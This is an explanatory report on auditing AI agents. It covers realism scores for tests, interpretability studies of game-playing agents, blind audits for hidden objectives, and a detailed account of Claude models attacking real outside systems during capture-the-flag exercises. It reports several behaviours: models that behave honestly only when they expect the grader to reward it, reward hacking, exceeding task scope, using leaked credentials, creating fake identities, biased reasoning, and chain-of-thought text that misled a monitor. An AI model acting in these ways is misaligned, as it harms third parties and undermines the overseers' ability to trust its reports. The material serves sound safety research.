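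A model's beliefs about its grader may matter more than whether it recognises a test. OpenAI extended the document-based test for reward-seeking, described earlier, to cover honesty. The model learnt either that its grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while the company's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required. Across such tests, its honesty depended on what it thought the grader rewarded. Such a model could pass every audit in which it expects a reward for honesty and still deceive people when it expects a reward for finishing the task.

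### Measuring realism

To make agents less likely to recognise a test, developers first need to measure how realistic an audit is. They can ask a language model to rate a transcript's realism from 0 to 10, but Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real conversations as tests. Its ratings also clustered around a few values, so they did not reflect small improvements.

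Kissane and colleagues instead use the *realism win rate*. A judge receives one audit transcript and one real transcript and has to decide which is the test. The researchers repeat this with many real transcripts and calculate

win rate = pairs in which the judge mistakes the audit for the real conversation / all pairs

A judge that can't tell the two items in a pair apart would be wrong about half of the time, so 50 per cent is the natural target for an audit's win rate. If the judge is wrong on 8 of 25 pairs, the win rate is 32 per cent.

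The result depends on the real transcripts used for comparison. Kissane and colleagues used 25 of the first author's coding sessions. These contain few high-stakes decisions, so a judge might pick the more dramatic transcript as the test. They therefore added a second set of 30 that included harmful requests and unusual situations from real conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still judged the harmful ones least realistic when these real transcripts were compared with each other. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

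*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test for comparing models and evaluations. It measures how reliably a model recognises that it is being evaluated and how easy each evaluation is to recognise.

### Making audits harder to recognise

An audit can look artificial because of its surroundings or because of the task itself. Auditors can avoid flaws in the surroundings, such as an implausible user message or contradictory tool results, but a test of whether a model will resist shutdown has to include a shutdown, even if that is unusual. *Petri 2.0* takes this distinction from earlier work by Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), they place models in the role of a research assistant at an AI company, test whether the models sabotage safety research, and check whether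 the models can tell the scenario from real use.

For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic added a filter that checks each of the auditor's messages and makes the auditor rewrite any that seem implausible. It also added more concrete background to the briefs. Together, the changes reduced how often Claude models mentioned a test by a median of 47.3 per cent, so a rate of 20 per cent would fall to about 10.5 per cent.

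As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. This probably does not mean they had become better behaved, because the rewritten scenarios placed the opportunity for misconduct later and surrounded it with routine material, and some models missed or ignored it. A tester who sees less misconduct in a more realistic audit should therefore check that the model noticed the opportunity.

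Kissane and colleagues took another approach, giving the auditor system prompts (a model's standing instructions), tool definitions and program code from real products. Across 50 audits with impossible tests, the average win rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated at about the same rate as before, so recognising the test may have had little effect on it, but the judge could still identify the audit in about two thirds of pairs.

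In an unusual scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, real material did not help, and the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the brief raised it to 15.0 per cent, and adding the real material raised it to only 19.3 per cent.

Auditors can also start from a real conversation. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) takes public coding sessions in which nothing went wrong and lets the auditor continue them. It also describes related methods, including LURE, which replays a real session and adds one final request that tests the model's alignment. Anthropic began some audits of Claude Mythos 5 with selected internal coding sessions. The early part of such an audit is real, so it contains no invented files or implausible users, but the auditor still has to invent what follows.

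*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) runs the target model inside a real coding product such as Claude Code, with its usual instructions and tools. The auditor drafts each message several times, using criticism from the target, and sends the most convincing version. This redrafting raised the win rate for all four models tested and reduced how often they mentioned a test. More redrafting brought further gains, but the win rate stayed below 50 per cent.

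Redrafting uses a lot of computing power. When the researchers instead used a similar amount to give the standard auditor more turns and branches, the audits were less realistic but found more concerning behaviour. Developers who want to find as many kinds of misconduct as possible may therefore do better with more turns and branches, while those who suspect that a model behaves well only in tests need the more realistic audits that redrafting produces.

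## What inspecting the network adds

Behavioural tests can expose a fault without showing its cause. A mouse that runs to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese may have failed to detect the cheese, or it may have detected it and gone elsewhere. Researchers can look for the answer in the agent's network. They can read every number in it, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

A network's *activations* are the intermediate numbers it calculates on the way from input to output. In the game-playing networks below, many layers arrange their activations in grids called *channels*. Each position in a channel corresponds to an area of the picture, so a channel that detects coins has high values wherever there is a coin.

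### Attribution, probes, sparse features and interventions

*Attribution* estimates how much each part of the input, or each activation, contributed to a particular output. The simplest method multiplies an activation by the output's sensitivity to a small change in it. This fails where the output has levelled off. Suppose an output is 10 times the activation of a coin detector until the activation reaches 1, and stays at 10 after that. At an activation of 2, a small change has no effect, so the method attributes none of the output to the detector.

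A method called integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the sensitivity as the activations grow from zero to their actual values:

attribution = a · (average of ∂F/∂a on the way from 0 to a)

Here F is the output and a is the activation. In the example, the sensitivity is 10 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 5. Multiplying this average by the activation of 2 gives the full 10.

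A *probe* is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a variable, such as whether a coin is in view, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information. Researchers often train a second probe on the raw input for comparison, because a probe may compute the answer itself.

*Sparse features* help when one activation responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, the tool Soubki and colleagues used to follow traits during training, approximates the activations h as a sum of directions:

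h ≈ Σ f_i · d_i

The autoencoder has many directions d_i, but training keeps most of their strengths f_i at zero for any given input. Researchers usually label each direction, or feature, by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

In an *intervention*, researchers change activations while the network is running and record what the agent does. They can remove a signal (*ablation*), replace it with its value from another situation (*resampling*), or push it in a chosen direction (*steering*).

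Only an intervention directly tests whether a signal influences behaviour. If the coin is always beside a wall, a probe for the coin may succeed by reading a wall detector. Even a signal that follows the coin may have no effect, because later layers may not use it. Attribution uses the network's actual sensitivities, but these describe the effect of tiny changes or of scaling all the activations together. Finding out what the agent would do without the coin signal requires removing only that signal.

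### Object detectors in CoinRun

In 2020, researchers used attribution to study an agent that played the original version of CoinRun and failed only about 1 level in 200. They calculated which activations in a middle layer raised or lowered the critic's estimate of future reward. They then grouped the channels into a few features and labelled each one from the screenshots that activated it most. Some features responded to coins, others to buzzsaws or enemies moving left.

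With these features displayed over the game, the researchers could follow failures frame by frame. In one, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it. The network had no memory, so the agent drifted right in mid-air and detected the buzzsaw too late. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, stepped off a box and landed on an enemy.

The network also misread objects. It once mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and its estimate of the agent's chance of finishing the level rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single frame. Another time it mistook the agent's grey-blue figure for a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94 to 85 per cent. Neither error lasted long enough to change what the agent did.

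To check their labels, the researchers edited the network so that the next layer no longer received a particular feature. If v is the feature's direction, the edit replaces the activations h with

h′ = h − v · (v · h) / ‖v‖²

They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had collided with when it failed.

| Version of the network | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right |
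|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Without the feature for enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The edits had the predicted effects and mostly left other abilities intact. Failures at enemies moving right also rose in the last row, possibly because enemies can change direction. The buzzsaw edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original agent failed at them in 32.2 per cent of levels. The edit increased buzzsaw failures by only about 39 per cent as much, so the network must have had another way to detect buzzsaws.

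The researchers found readable features only in agents that had trained on many different levels. They trained two networks for each number of levels, and two people judged what share of each network's features made sense. The table gives the average shares.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
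| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

An agent trained on only 100 levels can memorise them. One such network seemed to have learnt the number of steps to the end of each level, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. An agent that keeps meeting new levels has to recognise coins and enemies wherever they appear, which may be why its features correspond to objects that people can name.

The judgements were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge found 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75 per cent. The judges could also sometimes guess the number of training levels from the graphs. The researchers called their hypothesis highly unproven. If it is right, uniform training levels both encourage the agent to learn proxies and make its network harder for a tester to read.

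### What attribution added to the ignored coin

The 2020 agent had a coin feature that usually raised the critic's estimate, but this doesn't prove that the agent was seeking coins. In the original game, too, every level ended with both a coin and a long wall. If reaching the end should raise the estimate by 2 points, the network can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same total in training but different attributions.

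Langosco and colleagues made attribution maps for the critic of their own CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The direction of an object's effect was often hard to interpret (buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the critic's value estimate), so the researchers considered only the size of each effect. They concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, but that the maps alone could not rule out some influence from the coin.

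The comparison mentioned earlier was more informative. Across 950 images, a visible coin made no significant difference to the critic's estimate.

The maps also described only the critic. They pointed to the wall as a likely proxy, but only the test with the permeable wall showed that the agent's actions followed a different proxy.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in a 5-by-5 region at the upper right. They first observed the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the upper-right corner split at a fork. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so it did not simply seek the corner.

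Three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the agent's choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy. Always guessing "cheese" would have been 71.4 per cent accurate, so using the distances removed a little over a third of the errors. The straight-line distance mattered even after allowing for the number of steps to the cheese. Cheese that is close in a straight line therefore seems to attract the agent even if the path to it is long.

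Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network, with 128 channels and 32,768 activations. They inspected the channels by eye and found 11 whose high values tracked the cheese's position in the maze. So when an agent walks away from the cheese, the reason is probably not simply that it failed to detect it.

To test whether these channels affected behaviour, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely move at the fork changed. Over 200 mazes, it changed in 40 per cent of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. If the channels carried only the cheese's position, the 11 per cent figure should have been close to zero. The 40 per cent figure could still have been well below 100, because two cheese positions may call for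 the same move.

Changing a single activation could also steer the agent. Setting one position in one of the channels to a high value often made the agent go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the upper right corner.

The researchers measured control by the average probability (geometric mean) of the moves on the direct path to each target square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures include routes the agent would have favoured anyway. Real cheese on the target square attracted the agent more strongly than either edit, so the network must contain other cheese-seeking mechanisms that the researchers had not found.

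Another edit used the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to. A similar edit for the corner worked only when the difference was added. A researcher who tries an edit in only one direction could therefore wrongly conclude that a signal has no influence.

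### Plans in a puzzle game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks in the following studies had no built-in planning procedure, yet they played as if they planned ahead. For example, they solved more levels when they had extra time to compute before the first move. A large set of learnt rules of thumb could also produce this behaviour.

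In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used three steps to look for plans inside an agent's network. They trained probes to predict from the network's activations what the agent would later do on each square, tracked how these predictions changed as the agent computed, and then edited the activations to encode a different plan and see whether the agent followed it.

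One probe predicted whether a box would later leave a given square, and in which direction. It used only the activations for that square and had 160 parameters, but it far outperformed a probe trained on the game board. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the network first planned an obvious but impossible route, then replaced it with a longer one. Editing these plans could steer the agent.

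Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, compared how well several probes predicted with how often editing their readings changed the agent's action as intended. They used difficult levels and the smallest edit that would raise a probe's reading to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p · h) / ‖p‖²

Here p is the list of weights in the probe. The F1 score in the table measures prediction, with 100 as a perfect score.

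| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave each square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave each square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicted fairly well, but editing the representation it read almost never changed what the agent did. A researcher who looked only at the F1 scores might have concluded that the agent used all these variables to choose its moves.

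The 49.3 per cent for boxes probably understates the plan's influence, because the agent resisted edits that would have got a box stuck. The figure rises to 82.5 per cent if an edit counts as successful when it works for at least one of the alternative directions without getting a box stuck. When the editing stopped, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

### From probes to the mechanism

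A later study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), made the probes unnecessary. It inspected all 96 channels of the network's hidden state and found that 59 of them stored parts of the planned routes. In one channel, for instance, a high value on a square meant that the network planned to push a box right from there.

Editing the channels for the agent's own movement produced the intended action in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with at most 20.7 per cent with the earlier probe. The score for the box channels was 86.3 per cent. The probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that only correlated with the plan.

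The researchers then erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing this information from the 59 route channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing it from the other 37 reduced the share by 10.5 per cent. The larger number of channels does not explain the difference, because erasing the information from 37 randomly chosen route channels still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent. The researchers found no clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels.

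Examining the connections between channels showed how the network builds a plan. Some connections extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a blocked route and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. In one level, removing the connections responsible for this suppression left both routes active.

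The 2024 study found no mechanism for choosing between competing plans and tentatively concluded that the network did not search in this way. The same research group's later result on the same network shows that failing to find a mechanism is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

The mechanism also contained a small bias that nobody had set out to find. The agent loses 0.1 points for every move in Sokoban, so a correct estimate of a route's value should fall as the route gets longer. However, the route channels do not represent length. The network usually chooses the shorter route only because it grows all routes at about the same speed, so the shorter one usually connects first. "First to connect" is therefore a proxy for "shortest", and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The proxy is harmless in this game, but a tester who had only watched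 the agent play would have had little reason to suspect it.

### Decoding where a foraging agent will go

An agent in ForageWorld sees only a small part of a large world, whereas in Sokoban it sees the whole board. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and food runs out for a time wherever it eats. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied agents in ForageWorld with methods used to study animals.

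The researchers first studied behaviour and found patterns that the reward curves did not show. In each new world, a trained agent explored in widening loops from its starting point and later travelled directly between food patches it had already found. A statistical model of its choices showed that it favoured patches it had visited recently and those where it had seen many cows (its food), and avoided those where it had met predators.

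They then trained a linear decoder, a kind of probe, to predict the agent's position at other times from its current activations. Its predictions were better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the future. In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) argue that it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is planning a route to food, deciding moment by moment, or following a simple rule. They treat the decoder's success as a strong sign of planning.

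This evidence is weaker than that from Sokoban, because decoding does not show that the agent uses the information. If an agent moves in regular patterns, its position 50 steps later might be predictable even if it has not planned its route. To settle this, someone would have to edit the predicted position in the network and see whether the agent goes somewhere else.

The decoding also depended on how the researchers trained the agent. Besides earning reward, it had to report its own position relative to the start. Without this extra task, the decoder did no better than chance, and the agents performed worse in large worlds. The task made the network easier to decode but also changed the agent, so the findings may not hold for one trained on reward alone.

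### Partial and mistaken explanations

All these explanations are incomplete, which matters less for some claims than for others. Editing one activation can redirect the maze agent, whatever other mechanisms the network contains. But to declare an agent free of a bias, a developer needs to know that no mechanism in the network produces it. The Sokoban network is one of the most thoroughly explained networks of its size, but its unlabelled channels are enough to prevent such a claim.

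A plausible explanation can also be wrong. The coin feature in the 2020 CoinRun agent also responded to a colour that the game painted in the top left corner of the picture when the figure was running right at full speed. Someone who looked only at the coins would have missed this, and it could matter a great deal in an agent that may have learnt to run right instead of seeking coins.

The best way to check an explanation is to use it to predict something new. If certain connections in the Sokoban network extend routes, strengthening them should let the network plan longer ones. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the strength of these connections by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level.

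Interventions can also mislead. A large edit may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal play, so the agent's behaviour may change only because the network has stopped working properly. In the 2024 Sokoban study, strong edits sometimes caused random actions and weak ones did nothing, so the researchers searched for the strength that worked best. The ablation in the later study erased only a channel's memory and let the network recalculate the channel from the current picture, which kept the activations closer to those seen in training. That study also compared the result with an edit to other channels, which helps to separate a specific effect from general damage.

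A more serious objection is that the researchers knew roughly what to look for. Mini and colleagues chose a network already known to pursue the wrong goal, and Bush and colleagues probed for variables they expected a planner to need. A developer looking for an unknown bias doesn't have that guidance.

### Blind audits of language models

In a blind audit, researchers implant an objective in a model and ask other people to find it without telling them what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit the errors of reward models, the programs that score answers in training, even when this made its answers worse for users. The model did not admit this when asked.

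Four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it.

The result suggests that access helps, but it doesn't measure what inspecting the network contributes. Only one team worked without access, and it lacked the training data as well as the weights. The successful teams also combined sparse features with searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour.

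AuditBench, the set of 56 models with implanted behaviours mentioned earlier, allows a more systematic comparison. Its developers built a language-model agent to investigate each model and varied the tools it could use. This investigator did best with tools that needed only conversation with the model, especially those that used another language model to write many varied prompts. Tools for inspecting the network sometimes helped, but less. Some tools produced useful evidence when the developers tested them separately but did not make the investigator more successful, so finding a relevant feature is of little use if the investigator can't tell that it matters.

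Behavioural methods can therefore often find an implanted behaviour without access to the network. This may be partly because the behaviours in AuditBench appear in conversation once someone asks the right question. If a model misbehaves only in a situation the investigator never creates, these methods would miss the misbehaviour, but the network might still contain readable signs of the objective.

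How researchers implant a behaviour also affects how easily an audit finds it. In AuditBench, models that had learnt the behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than those that had learnt it from example conversations. A bias that arises by accident during reinforcement learning may be harder to find than either, so success rates on implanted behaviours may not apply to it. Researchers still need implanted behaviours to compare methods, because they can score an audit only if they know what it should find.

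## Tracing an observed failure to its cause

Auditors can find a hidden objective without learning what in training produced it. To stop a failure from coming back, developers have to trace it to a particular piece of code, reward or set of training situations.

Suppose testers have watched an agent run past a coin. The procedure below starts with tests that take little effort and those that later steps depend on.

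1. **Reproduce the failure.** Rerun the same checkpoint from the same start many times and record how often it fails. This rate is the baseline for later comparisons. If the failure never recurs in 100 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.
2. **Check the code and the grader.** Run scripted players whose correct scores are known. Inspect the test environment too, because the fault may lie there.
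3. **Compare the reward with the intended outcome on training levels.** An agent that earns high rewards there without collecting coins points to a faulty reward. One that collects them there and fails only elsewhere points to a distribution shift.
4. **Test competence on the changed levels.** Check that the agent can still see the coin and clear the obstacles.
5. **Repeat with other seeds.** A failure in one agent out of ten may be an accident of that run, while a failure in all ten probably comes from the recipe.
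6. **Find the checkpoint where the behaviour appears.** Include the model from before reinforcement learning, which may already have the trait. With 64 checkpoints, testing the middle one and halving the range each time takes six tests, provided the behaviour doesn't come and go.
7. **Retrain with one factor changed.** Start two runs from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour appeared, change one thing in one of them, and compare the results over several seeds.

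| Cause | Typical sign | Confirming test | Common false lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation error | A scripted player gets the wrong score, or the return exceeds the possible maximum | Correct the code and retrain | Blaming a hard task for a mediocre return |
| Reward defect | Reward rises on training levels while a stricter measure stalls | Correct the reward and retrain | Mistaking honest but weak work for reward hacking |
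| Selection effect | A trait spreads, although removing it from an answer leaves the reward unchanged | Break the link between the trait and success, then retrain | Blaming reinforcement learning for a trait the model already had |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The agent does the task on training levels but competently pursues something else on changed ones | Add levels that separate the two goals and retrain | Mistaking an unseen object for an unwanted one |
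| Capability failure | The agent gets stuck or acts erratically on changed levels | Make the level easier or the object more visible, and see whether the intended behaviour returns | Seeing a purpose in a habitual path |
| Faulty test environment | The failure occurs in only one test set-up | Repair the set-up and rerun the same agent | Blaming the set-up for everything the agent did in it |

### What a matching sign is worth

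A sign from the table rarely identifies the cause on its own, because different causes can produce the same sign. Suppose a developer considers a reward defect and goal misgeneralisation equally likely, then observes a sign that occurs in 80 per cent of reward defects and 40 per cent of cases of goal misgeneralisation. The probability of a reward defect rises only from 50 to 67 per cent. Timing can also mislead, because a habit that appears just after a new batch of environments enters training may instead come from a change to the grader in the same week.

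Retraining tests a suspected cause directly. Suppose a developer retrains 10 agents with the old reward and 10 with a corrected reward, and 9 of the first group run past the coin but only 1 of the second does. If the correction had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance in only about 1 in 900 such comparisons.

Even this evidence has limits. If either of two faults can produce a behaviour on its own, correcting only one leaves the behaviour in place, as with the swapped object codes in levels where every coin stood beside the wall. A fix can also work without reversing the original cause. For example, placing coins randomly might stop an agent from running right even if a bug first caused the behaviour.

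Retraining a large language model is expensive, so developers may first rerun the finished model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often after editing its input. This is also called resampling, although it replaces text rather than activations. It can show what an action depends on in that situation, but not which part of training created the dependence.

### Four break-ins during safety tests

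Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) applies several of these methods to four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, all built by one outside partner, in which they had to retrieve secret text from a practice target. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

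Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 outside machines installed. It then used credentials leaked by one of those machines to enter a company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, and broke into another organisation's system while looking for it.

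The remaining incident involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, which had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but another misconfiguration had disabled the command for doing so. It eventually entered a third party's machine. Anthropic considers this incident the least worrying, though its assessment is only preliminary.

The open connection let the models reach real systems, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. To explain why the models attacked those systems, Anthropic points to two learnt behaviours. One is *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is *recklessness*, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

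A separate incident supports this distinction. Anthropic notes that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test of its own. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press for the code's approval. Because the access was deliberate, the misconduct can't have depended on a connection left open by mistake.

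But faults in the exercises also affected what the models did. None of the prompts in the four incidents specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic tested another fault, the lack of a way to end a broken task, by telling the internal research model that it could do so without penalty. When rerun from the point where it discovered that its target was gone, the model always gave up within four turns. When rerun from a later point, where it was considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40 per cent of the time. A way to end the task would therefore probably have prevented this attack, even with the connection open and the model unchanged.

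### Editing the evidence in front of Mythos 5

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. To find out whether it could have recognised that it was not, Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident to a separate instance of the model, without the rest of the transcript. These instances judged that 79 per cent of the outputs came from real systems. In its original chain of thought, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in only three cases (about 1 per cent). It treated 72 per cent of the outputs as simulated and did not address the question for the other 27 per cent.

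This gap partly reflects differences other than bias. The separate instances were answering a direct question, whereas the original model had to raise the matter itself. The original model had also read a prompt saying it was offline, which was a fair reason to expect a simulation at first. Still, the comparison shows that the model could recognise most of the evidence when shown it in isolation.

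The researchers also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged this in about 88 per cent of its answers shortly after deciding to publish the package, but almost never by the time it published. The rate was also higher when they described the answer as a private note that no operator would read (27 per cent) than when they asked an ordinary question (13 per cent).

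They then edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs of a real system such as genuine certificate details. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45 per cent. Adding signs of realism or of simulation at an earlier decision point also did not significantly change its actions. If the model had attacked only because it mistakenly believed the target was not real, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

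Mythos 5 did act differently when the preceding output included an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. It never went on to publish by the original route, and in 22 per cent of these reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already started. To test this, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing it had read, it stopped immediately in 90 per cent of reruns. This fell to 55 per cent when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, and to 40 per cent when three turns did.

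Each rerun kept the earlier part of the transcript, so some of the misconduct may have been a continuation of what was already there. The unambiguous statement may also not have the same effect elsewhere. Kumari reports that in the UK institute's investigation, Mythos 5 continued its attack even when told that the target was a real person unrelated to the test.

### Different reasons for similar attacks

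Opus 4.7 wrote openly that its target was a real website. In reruns, it acted against the site about 69 per cent of the time. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business left the rate at about 67 per cent. Adding a notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read from the site and altered nothing. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero.

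Its attack therefore seems to have depended on assuming that it had permission. The model made this assumption carelessly, questioning it in only 1.5 per cent of reruns. When Anthropic asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always acknowledged that it had no such permission. A developer who had seen only the attacks might have tried to fix both models by making real systems easier to recognise, but that would not have fixed Opus 4.7.

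The internal research model had investigated whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Later, it recognised a company's name and ended its attack. This was not a reliable safeguard. When the researchers reran the model from that point, it backed down within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, and never when the company's name was fictitious. When they began its reasoning with a sentence saying that the company was real, it always backed down. With a neutral sentence in the same place, it did so 14 per cent of the time, so part of the effect may have come from inserting a sentence at all.

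Even at a rate of 5.5 per cent per ten actions, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time if every block of ten were an independent chance to stop. If its decisions are strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

### Reading activations for unspoken doubt

The researchers used two tools to look for doubts that Mythos 5 did not express. A *natural language autoencoder* turns a model's activations into a descriptive paragraph. The *template lens* measures how much an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word.

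The model called its environment simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these (19 per cent), the autoencoder's description suggested that something was real, although the surrounding text did not. The template lens found raised signals for words such as "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched text. Of the 2,430 answers in which the model said its actions were harmless and its environment simulated, 103 produced repeated descriptions of rationalisation.

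Anthropic considers these results weak evidence of hidden doubt and inconclusive on their own. The autoencoder's descriptions can contain false details, and the template lens only gives scores for single words. A description such as "building a justification for continuing" may also have a harmless explanation, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated.

For the internal research model, the researchers also compared two kinds of answer. They found the rationalisation signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway, and no reliable signal in answers in which it accepted that the targets were real and stopped. But at that rate of about 5 per cent, a comparison group would need about 60 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of containing even one signal.

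Both tools only read activations, so neither can show that hidden doubt affected what a model did.

### Revising the first explanation

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic revised this explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

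The same reasoning text can mislead automated monitors. A monitor that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 transcript flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. It flagged about half when the researchers removed the chain of thought and left the actions and their results.

The first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch that also had internet access. Staff discovered the Opus 4.6 incident only in August, after finding that batch. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. A language model reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that passed a first filter, so the result depends on how well both the filter and the model detect such cases.

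METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. It will have access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), also published by METR, is separate from this investigation and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report from August. METR's November report on Anthropic's use of AI in its own research is also separate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The explanations based on reruns and activations therefore come from Anthropic, which trained the models.

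### Other models in the same position

Researchers can also leave the transcript unedited and have a different model continue it. In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to take the next step about 23 per cent of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 every time. In the internal research model's transcript, however, Opus 5 almost never declined. Because the newer models were continuing another model's work, these results may not predict how they would behave on a task they had started themselves.

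To test whole runs, Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. At that sample size, the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is well within the margin of error.

The absolute rates are hard to interpret, as in Anthropic's other automated audits. Nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission, and some models correctly treated the exercise as a simulation.

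The ranking of the models is uncertain too. Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in only 22 per cent of the simulated runs, fewer than either newer model, but it had attacked a real company. In another set of scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox in 70 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 in 59 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Mythos 5 did badly in both tests, but the order of the other models changed considerably.

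### Looking for the cause in training

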